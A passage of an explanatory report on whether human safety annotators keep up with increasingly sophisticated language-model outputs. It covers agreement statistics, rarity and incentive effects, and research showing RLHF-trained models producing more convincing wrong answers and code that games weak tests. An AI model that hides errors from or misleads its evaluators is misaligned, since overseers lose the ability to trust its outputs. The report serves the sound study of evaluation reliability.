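# Whether human annotators keep pace with increasingly sophisticated model outputs in safety evaluation

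## What is a human safety label, and what would it mean for annotators to fall behind?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, sometimes produce text that helps someone do harm, states a falsehood or misleads the reader. Developers, auditors and academic researchers run safety evaluations to find out how often this happens. Much of this work relies on annotators, or raters, who are people paid or recruited to read and judge a model's outputs. Each judgement they record is a safety label, which may be "safe" or "unsafe", or a grade for how harmful, false or misleading the output is.

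Models change faster than annotators and their written instructions do. A new version may write longer and more fluent answers, refuse fewer requests outright, and go wrong in ways that nobody had seen when the annotators learned the task. This raises the worry that human labels are becoming a worse guide to what models do. The worry is reasonable but vague, because several different things could go wrong with the labels, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The usual statistics for label quality are also hard to interpret, because they can change a lot even when the annotators are exactly as good as before.

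### How annotators produce a safety label

A team chooses prompts, runs them through one or more models and saves the outputs. It writes a guideline that explains to annotators when each label applies. Several annotators then label each output, at least for part of the sample, and the team combines their labels into one, most simply by majority vote.

Labelling procedures vary widely. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged whether each sampled item broke the relevant safety rule. They saw the rule and the item's risk category. For *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators sorted 3,000 outputs into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, using definitions and examples of each category. More than one annotator labelled each output in part of that sample, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

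To judge whether annotators are right, researchers need a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams. They distinguish gold labels, which often come from experts, from "silver" labels, which combine the annotators' own answers. Scoring annotators against their own majority vote measures how much each person agreed with the group, but it cannot show that the group was wrong.

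Some safety questions have no uncontested reference. A chemist can check whether a synthesis route works, but no comparable check settles whether a joke about a religious group is acceptable. Harvey and colleagues therefore separate error, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine an answer, and from subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's values. Of these three, only error is a failing of the annotator.

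The most visible use of safety labels is to calculate a model's unsafe rate, the share of its outputs that count as unsafe. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported unsafe rates from 2% to 33% across eleven recent models on one set of prompts. On a harder set, which hid the harmful request inside an elaborate but ordinary-looking task, eight of the eleven exceeded 40%. Developers also use human labels to train safety classifiers, which flag dangerous text, and reward models, which predict which outputs people rate highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

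Increasingly, researchers use a small number of human labels to check an LLM judge, a language model that labels outputs in place of a person, and then rely on the judge for a much larger number of labels. Li and colleagues checked the judge they used against human labels on 236 responses. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two annotators label 1,050 prompt-response pairs, found that an LLM judge matched them well enough, and used the judge to label all 41,944 pairs in their collection. Any mistake the annotators share matters more in this arrangement, because a judge that makes the same mistake looks more accurate in the check than one that avoids it.

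### What falling behind could mean

Annotators fall behind in the most literal sense when they mislabel a larger share of new outputs than of old ones, judged against a reliable reference label. Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of this. If 2% of a model's outputs are unsafe, an annotator who labels everything safe is 98% accurate but misses every unsafe output. The missed-error rate, which is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that annotators accept as right or safe, is often more informative.

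Annotators might also agree less. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Self-agreement, which few studies measure, is how often one annotator gives an item the same label again later. Falling agreement may mean that outputs have become harder to judge, or that the guideline no longer settles the cases annotators see. A team can compute agreement without knowing any correct answers, which partly explains its popularity. Most of the annotation managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement and felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data, though they acknowledged that it does not imply correctness.

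Finally, the annotators may be as good as ever while their old labels stop being useful. Each label is still true of the output the annotator read, but it no longer supports conclusions about a new model's outputs because the output distribution (what the model produces and how often) has shifted. Mishra and colleagues ran the same 6,000 prompts through seven openly available models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, and exactly one did so for 159. The harmful rate ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model. The study compared different models rather than successive versions of one model. Still, a harmful answer from one model was such weak evidence about another model's answer to the identical prompt that there is little reason to expect old labels to apply equally well to a new generation of models.

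A mismatch between old and new labels does not prove that the old ones have expired, though. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators judged the harmfulness of prompts already labeled in an earlier dataset, WildGuardMix. The two sets of labels matched on 72% of prompts, and the differences were concentrated among adversarial ones. The prompts were the same, so no output distribution had shifted. But they had been chosen for difficulty, and the new annotators had to infer the user's intent and write it down before grading the harm. Either factor could explain the gap, as could mistakes in either set of labels.

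Annotators can also become less accurate while still agreeing with each other. Suppose an older model produces 10 unsafe outputs in 100, all of them blatant, and two annotators flag all 10. A newer model also produces 10, but five are subtle, such as medical advice with one wrong dosage that only a pharmacist would notice. Both annotators flag the five blatant ones and pass the rest. They agree on every item in both rounds, but the share of unsafe outputs they miss rises from zero to half.

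Lower agreement can also go with better final labels. Suppose three annotators each label 100 outputs as safe or unsafe and get 10 wrong. If they all mislabel the same 10, any two of them agree on all 100 outputs, but the majority vote is wrong on 10. If none of their errors overlap, any two agree on only 80, but the majority vote is right every time.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the point a formal shape. In their model an annotator's label is the item's true value plus an error, and the error has separate parts:

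error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + noise of the occasion

Comparing annotators with one another shows their individual tendencies, and asking the same person twice measures the noise in their answers. But if an item pushes everybody towards the same wrong answer, neither comparison will detect the error. Only a check from outside the group, such as an expert's review, can reveal it.

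The figures from *BabelSafe* suggest that annotators do tend to depart from a reference on the same items. Individual annotators matched the dataset's label on 72.6% of model responses. If each of the ten had departed from it independently, at the same rate on every item, six or more would have matched it about 89% of the time. The majority actually matched it on 82.7%. A language model produced the reference labels, and the responses were designed to be close to policy boundaries, so the annotators may well have been right on some of the items where they disagreed with the dataset. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to the items. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may therefore inflate agreement.

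### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Percentage agreement, written *a* here as a proportion, is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the number of items. Its weakness is plain when nearly all outputs are safe: two people who barely read them will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

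kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e), where e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that each annotator calls unsafe, and e is how often the two would agree if they kept those shares but labelled independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that this chance term goes wrong when one label is rare. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, supposed instead that annotators guess on only some items, by the toss of a coin, and estimated the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels split. The result is AC1:

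AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2q(1 − q)

with q the average of p₁ and p₂.

If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 outputs and each calls 10% unsafe, then e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. For AC1, g = 0.18, which gives 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88. If each calls 50% unsafe at the same level of agreement, e and g are both 0.50 and both coefficients are 0.80. The table adds two cases in which the annotators flag the same number of outputs but their labels are otherwise unrelated.

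| Two annotators, 100 outputs | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each calls 50% unsafe | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each calls 10% unsafe | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Each calls 10% unsafe, at random | 82% (expected) | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Each calls 10% unsafe, never the same output | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

The 0.44 reflects a real difference in how far the annotators agree on which outputs are unsafe. When each annotator flags 10 of 100 outputs and they agree on 90 overall, they have flagged only 5 in common, so they disagree about half of the outputs each one flagged. In the 50% case, they share 45 of 50. That difference matters to anyone who needs the labels to pick out dangerous outputs, but it doesn't show that the annotators in the 10% case are worse at the job.

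Gwet's algebra makes this precise. Assume that an annotator is equally likely to be right about safe and unsafe outputs, and that the two annotators err independently, with accuracies c₁ and c₂. They then agree at the rate

a = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

and the true unsafe rate does not appear in the formula. Two annotators who are each right 94.7% of the time will agree on 90% of items whatever the model does. On a model whose outputs are unsafe half the time, their kappa is 0.80. On a model with a true unsafe rate of 5.3% they call about 10% of outputs unsafe, since a few per cent of the many safe ones get a wrong flag, and their kappa is 0.44. So both of the 90% cases in the table could come from the same pair of people, with the same skill. At the two ends of the range that Li and colleagues reported, 2% and 33%, this pair would score 0.24 and 0.78. A drop in kappa from one model generation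 to the next may therefore mean only that the newer models misbehave less often.

In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, drew on psychiatric interviews to argue that AC1 is the more stable coefficient. When two clinicians agreed on 17 of 19 patients about antisocial personality disorder, kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87, almost exactly as in the worked example.

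Vach and Gerke (2023) disagree in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, and their objection looks strong for safety labels. They note that g is the rate at which two independent annotators who flag the same share of outputs would disagree. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the unsafe rate moves away from one half. In the last rows of the table, which apply this argument to safety labels, annotators who flag outputs at random, or who never flag the same output, still have an AC1 above 0.75. When the rare label matters most, AC1 can hide a complete failure to find the same harms. Vach and Gerke also warn against describing AC1 values with the verbal scale ("moderate", "substantial") used for kappa.

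The choice of coefficient makes a large difference for the labels that Mishra and colleagues collected. Their two annotators agreed on 92.6% of the 1,050 pairs, with a kappa of 0.66, but AC1 calculated from the same totals would be about 0.90. One annotator marked 161 responses harmful and the other 103. These totals imply that both flagged 93 responses, only the first flagged another 68, and only the second flagged another 10. The annotators seem to have had different thresholds for harm, which is more useful to know than any of the coefficients.

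Percentage agreement can also mislead, because it can change with the share of outputs that are unsafe even when annotators' accuracy doesn't. It stays constant in Gwet's formula only because the formula assumes that annotators are equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs. In safety work, they may well miss unsafe outputs more often than they wrongly flag safe ones. For example, two independent annotators might each catch 70% of unsafe outputs and correctly pass 98% of safe ones. Even if these rates stay the same, when the unsafe share falls from 33% to 2%, their agreement rises from 84% to 95% and their AC1 from 0.74 to 0.95, while their kappa falls from 0.55 to 0.28.

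## Why might human judgement adapt more slowly than model outputs?

Kappa can fall from one model generation to the next even if annotators are as good as before. There are also reasons to expect annotators to get worse at catching problems in new outputs. These reasons involve how developers train models, how people judge text, and how employers organise and pay for the work. There is little direct evidence from safety labelling. Most of the experiments below used luggage scans, coloured dots, blood cells or job applications, so they show only what could happen to safety annotators.

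### Training removes the errors that people catch

In RLHF, annotators rate an output lower when they notice something wrong with it. The reward model learns to give similar outputs low scores, and training then makes the chatbot produce fewer of them. Training does little to remove errors that annotators overlook, because those errors don't lower the chatbot's reward. The remaining errors are disproportionately ones that people miss, so annotators catch a smaller share of them than before, even if their skill hasn't changed.

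Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 200 errors on a fixed set of prompts. Of these, 160 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Annotators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, for a total of 156, or 78%. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 16 and 36. At the same rates, annotators now catch about 14 of the obvious errors and 11 of the subtle ones, or 48% of the total.

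The number of errors that slip past the annotators has fallen from 44 to about 27, although anyone who looked only at the catch rate would conclude that the annotators had become much worse. Missed errors have become rarer among both obvious and subtle errors, so the model does less undetected harm however one weighs the two kinds.

Training can also increase the number of subtle errors. A reward model built on human labels scores a well-hidden error almost as highly as a correct answer, and hiding a mistake may be easier to learn than correcting it. If 54 of the obvious errors that disappeared had become subtle ones, the model would now make 16 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones.

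| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 40 | 78% | 44 |
| After training that removes errors | 16 | 36 | 48% | about 27 |
| After training that also hides errors | 16 | 90 | 39% | about 65 |

In the last row, the model makes barely half as many errors as at the start, but annotators miss a larger number of them. At these catch rates, the number missed exceeds its old level once there are 61 or more subtle errors. If a missed subtle error does three times the harm of a missed obvious one, 47 subtle errors are enough to raise the total harm.

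In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a similar feedback loop, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. The next section describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues that addresses whether RLHF produces more errors that people miss.

The selection argument assumes that annotators still catch each kind of error at the same rate and that only the mix of errors changes. Researchers could test this by planting old, obvious errors in a new model's outputs. If annotators missed more of these than they used to, the change in mix could not be the whole explanation. The argument also becomes weaker the more developers train on signals other than ordinary annotators' labels. Software tests and expert reviewers catch some errors that annotators miss, so training on these signals can remove subtle errors as well.

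### Annotators rely on surface cues that models learn to supply

Checking whether a long answer is true takes effort, and people often judge something easier instead. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of a student who read fluently at age four. When people guess her university grades, most choose a figure about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts grades poorly. An annotator may similarly judge whether an answer reads as if an expert wrote it, rather than whether it is correct.

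When a person writes fluently, that is often a fair sign that they are accurate. Someone who writes fluently about drug interactions and cites the right papers has usually studied the subject. Fluency is a less reliable sign with language models. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and that generative models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. RLHF can make fluency less reliable still. If annotators give polished answers higher ratings, training makes more answers polished, including the wrong ones.

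Suppose an annotator approves every polished answer without checking it and checks the others properly. If 30 of an older model's 100 wrong answers are polished, and 90 of a newer model's 100 are, the number the annotator misses rises from 30 to 90. The newer model's mistakes may be no harder to find, but most of them are now in answers the annotator doesn't check.

Most of the evidence that people judge this way comes from users. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents also used shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People probably take confidence as a sign of accuracy too. Kahneman and Klein observe that people who feel sure of a judgement present it assertively,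 and that others then believe it more than they should. A model can write assertively whatever its chances of being right.

However, annotators may be harder to impress than users, because their job is to find fault with an answer rather than to get one. They also know that a machine wrote the text. In experiments that Naito cites, people judged the same content less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true. Such general suspicion makes annotators flag more outputs without helping them pick the right ones.

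To test whether surface cues mislead annotators, researchers could write a plain and a polished version of each of a set of wrong answers, keeping the mistake the same, and compare how often annotators accept each version. If annotators missed the mistakes equally often in both versions, surface cues could not explain why they miss more errors in newer outputs.

### When failures become rare, people move the line

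As models improve, annotators may see unsafe outputs less often, and rarity alone can change how people judge. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching images become much less accurate when the target seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly because airport screeners and radiologists face the same problem.

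Researchers explain the low-prevalence effect by separating sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before answering "yes, that's a target". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one in which targets appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

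People are more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An evaluation in which 5% of outputs are unsafe could easily contain a category of harm that is just as rare.

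A majority vote does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority of seven students missed even more. The reason is simple. If three people each catch a target with probability *p*, independently of one another, then the majority catches it with probability

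p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people vote independently and each has a 0.70 probability of catching a target, the majority catches it with probability 0.78. At the students' average of 0.489, the majority catches it with probability 0.484. When people miss a target more often than they catch it, adding voters makes the result slightly worse.

Other experiments found the opposite shift. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200, people began to call purple dots blue. They did so even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer or paid to keep their standard constant. In the experiment closest to safety labelling, people read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided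 whether to allow each one. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The two effects bias safety labels in opposite directions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, 20 might be unsafe and another 100 borderline but acceptable. Annotators with a stricter criterion for "unsafe" might flag only 12 of the unsafe outputs, for a measured unsafe rate of 1.2%, which makes the model look safer than it is. Annotators whose idea of "unsafe" has widened might flag all 20 unsafe outputs and 30 borderline ones, for a rate of 5%, which hides some of the model's progress. If annotators miss 8 unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 8 borderline ones, the measured rate is the correct 2%, even though they missed 40% of the unsafe outputs.

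Feedback helps to explain which way people's judgements shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge blue and purple dots with or without feedback on each answer. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people with feedback called fewer dots blue, and people without it called more dots blue. The researchers suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more careful about saying "blue". They suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", suspect they have become too strict, and overcorrect.

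Annotators get little feedback, but a lack of feedback doesn't always lead people to widen the category. The students in the blood-cell experiment got none during the main task, and they missed half the targets. The experimenters had told them beforehand what proportion of cells would be cancerous, which may have had the same effect as feedback. In several more realistic tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the strict bias without reliably widening the category. Annotators' beliefs about the unsafe rate may therefore matter a good deal. They may start to miss unsafe outputs if they have heard that the new model is very safe, or to flag borderline cases if they have simply pressed "safe" for an hour.

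Neither shift is inevitable in safety evaluation, because researchers choose the prompts. On the harder prompts that Li and colleagues used, unsafe outputs were far from rare for most models, whereas most low-prevalence conditions in visual search research use a prevalence between 2% and 5%. To test whether rarity affects its own annotators, an evaluation team can place the same outputs in two batches, one with many other unsafe outputs and one with few. If the labels on the shared outputs match, rarity is not changing the annotators' threshold for calling an output unsafe.

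### Annotators seldom learn whether they were right

Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They wrote a paper to settle their disagreement, and agreed that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that correlate with the outcome, and the person must have an adequate chance to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could sense a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, because the infection has early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock traders lack such cues, because the current price would already reflect any public sign of a future price.

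Safety annotators rarely get the feedback that the second condition requires. Unlike the nurse, who finds out within days whether the infant was infected, an annotator submits a label and opens the next task. On most items, nobody has established the right answer. As Lyu and colleagues point out about screening work in general, anyone who could give perfect feedback would not need the screeners. The first condition, that cues remain valid, is also in doubt. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that expertise develops more readily when what people judge stays the same over time. In that review, livestock judges and grain inspectors did well, while court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Model outputs change with every release, so a cue that was valid for one model may mislead annotators on the next.

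Annotators learn even more slowly when errors are rare. Suppose a new kind of error appears in one output in 200, and an annotator reads 100 outputs a day. The annotator will see the error about once every two days, so seeing 30 examples will take 60 working days, or 12 weeks. This assumes that someone points out each one. An annotator who misses an error and is never told about it learns nothing from it, or learns that outputs of that kind are acceptable.

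Annotators who have fallen behind may still feel confident, so their confidence is weak evidence that they have kept up. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain about how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate.

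People can also learn the wrong lesson from bad feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. If an annotation platform tells workers only whether they matched the majority, they learn to predict the majority's answers, including its mistakes.

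Even accurate feedback has side effects. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after every trial became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who never did. Changing which items receive feedback may help. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The remaining third came with the right answer, and the researchers varied the share of these that showed cancerous cells. When that share was also 20%, individuals giving yes-or-no answers missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

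The same experiment supports the idea that rarity makes people too strict about what they report as a target, more than it makes them worse at recognising one. When 20% of the cells in both streams were cancerous, pooled yes-or-no labels from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Another group gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected for the bias they had measured on images with known answers. The pooled labels then missed about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%, so people evidently had most of the information they needed.

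This mechanism would be a much weaker explanation if annotators got better at catching new kinds of error without feedback. A later section covers the evidence on gains from practice, which bears on this question.

### Outputs get longer while time and pay per task stay fixed

Many platforms pay by the task. Suppose the fee is $1 and a typical output is 300 words. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute spends 1.25 minutes reading it and another 1.75 minutes checking it, and so earns $20 an hour. If the next model writes 1,200 words for the same prompt, equally careful work takes 12 minutes and earns $5 an hour. To keep earning $20, the annotator has to finish in three minutes, which is enough time to read 60% of the output but leaves no time to check it. Unless the guideline, the fee or the deadline changes, it makes sense for the annotator to skim and therefore rely more on surface cues.

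SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises interviews in the *Guardian* with AI raters who described vague instructions, minimal training, unrealistic time limits and medical questions they were not qualified to assess. The article's writer, who had done similar work, also found the time too short. These accounts show that some raters feel rushed, but not how many do or whether longer outputs are the cause.

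Better evidence that time matters comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners who were given fewer hours for each application when they were promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. This is worrying for safety work because an annotator who finds nothing wrong in a hurried reading will likewise tend to record "safe".

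Naito builds a general model on this observation. Review can be thorough only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L the reviewer time each needs, and C the reviewer time available. If the load V × L grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, and extra reviewers postpone this only briefly. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years.

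Naito's model fits patent offices and scientific journals better than safety evaluation, because it assumes that outsiders decide how many items arrive, whereas an evaluation team decides how many outputs to label. If each output takes four times as long, the team can label 250 instead of 1,000. Its estimate would be less precise, with the standard error on a 5% unsafe rate doubling from about 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, but the labels need not be less accurate. The risk to accuracy comes from holding both the sample size and the budget constant. Naito also assumes a range of growth rates for L, including zero, rather than measuring them. Platforms record how long annotators spend on each task, so a team can check whether annotation time has kept pace with output length.

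### Vigilance costs more as errors become rare

An employer could respond by paying for accuracy instead of speed. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Checking an AI system's work takes effort on every item, but that effort is rewarded only when the system has made a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the expected reward for checking shrinks, so the employer must pay more to keep people checking.

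Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version of the argument. An AI assistant proposes an answer that is wrong with probability *p*. A worker who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches a wrong answer with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). If the employer pays R for each correct answer, the worker keeps adding effort until one more unit of it brings in exactly what it costs:

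R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the pay needed for effort e is R = e/p, where p is the AI's error rate. To get half of full effort, the employer must pay 5 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In each case, even full effort costs the worker only half a unit. Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme that bases pay only on accuracy can avoid this rise in pay. Spot checks, questions with known answers and bonuses for agreeing with other workers all fail in the same way, though the cost may rise more slowly than 1/p.

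Their solution is for the employer to make the assistant give a wrong answer on a random fraction *r* of tasks and pay a bonus *b* to workers who correct it. In the simple case, effort becomes *r* × *b*, whatever the assistant's real error rate. With mistakes planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 units, workers again put in half of full effort, and the bonuses cost the employer an average of a quarter of a unit per task. Planted mistakes also make errors more common, which should counteract the strictness that develops when errors are rare. They work only if workers cannot tell them from real ones, which becomes harder to ensure as real errors become subtler.

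Safety annotators often judge outputs without an assistant, but the same logic can apply. If unsafe outputs are rare, annotators paid for each correct label can earn nearly the maximum with no effort by labelling everything safe. Flat pay per task is worse because it gives them no financial reason to be vigilant, whatever the error rate. Annotators may also care about doing the job well, which the incentive model does not include.

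Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment which suggests that workers put in less effort when AI assistance is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 job applications, and some received recommendations from an AI system whose quality varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

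Paying less attention as an AI system improves can be reasonable. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI system. If the worker judges the system correctly, they should spend less attention on each project as the system improves, and total output rises. A better system can lead to worse results only when the worker overrates it, and then only over part of the range. This result does not carry over well to safety evaluation. A company producing reports can tolerate a few uncaught errors in exchange for more good reports, but an evaluation exists to count errors, so an annotator who sensibly relaxes because errors are rare makes the count unreliable.

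The incentive argument also depends on errors being unpredictable. Bastani and Cachon find that oversight costs less when a system is reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others, because people know where to look. An evaluation team that can tell its annotators which topics are risky may therefore avoid much of the problem. This advantage shrinks to the extent that people catch the errors they can anticipate and training then removes them, leaving the less predictable ones.

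### People also learn about AI by using it

Even if all these mechanisms are at work, annotators might still keep up, because people learn. Someone who has read a thousand chatbot answers may know that a confident citation proves little, or that a model tends to get dosages wrong. Dell'Acqua found some learning of this kind among recruiters. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved, and the effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

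They learned, however, from a system that was visibly unreliable. People have fewer chances to learn from a better system's errors, and may not seek them out. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person supervising a machine never finds out whether it is better than they are, because they check it selectively and explore too little. They also cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly when they could use the AI tools of the time. Even afterwards, the programmers believed the tools had saved them time. If people can misjudge an AI tool's effect on their own working hours, experience alone may not correct their beliefs about errors they never noticed.

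People may also draw the wrong conclusions from the errors they do notice. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people expect AI to find hard what people find hard. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry" while doing well on tasks most people find difficult. An annotator who sees a model solve an advanced chemistry problem might reasonably stop checking its arithmetic, as they would with a human chemist, and miss an error there.

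Annotators' experience also helps less if it doesn't transfer well from one model to the next. The seven models that Mishra and colleagues compared gave harmful answers to largely different prompts, so knowing which prompts elicit harmful answers from one model may not help much with another. Knowing what a harmful answer looks like could still transfer if different models fail in similar ways.

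## Do people miss more errors as model outputs become more sophisticated?

To test whether annotators miss more errors, researchers have to give people model outputs of differing sophistication and score their judgments against reference labels. Only one of the studies below compares people's accuracy on a model's outputs before and after a change in its training, and other researchers have since disputed how that training worked. The rest show how people handle difficult outputs but include no easier set for comparison.

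### Judging a model before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test. On QuALITY, a reading test, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answers. On APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests.

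The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each model to imitate good examples and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY answers and another trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This imitated the annotators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

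Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Annotators had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice.

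The missed-error rate (called the false positive rate in the paper's abstract) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS. In relative terms, annotators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs on each task.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted: before RLHF | After | All verdicts that were wrong: before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on QuALITY answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
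| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, yet annotators' approval rose by 6 to 14 points. Anyone relying on the annotators would have concluded that RLHF had made the models better at the tasks.

The missed-error rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question on the reading task had two possible answers, so both versions must have picked the same wrong one. Only the argument for that answer changed, and it became more convincing. This rules out the selection effect described earlier, in which training removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones.

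The annotators were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most annotators: 71% and 76% in the two reading comparisons, and 90% of the programmers. The statistical evidence for the programmers is weak, however, because there were only ten of them (p = 0.049).

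### What made the wrong outputs convincing

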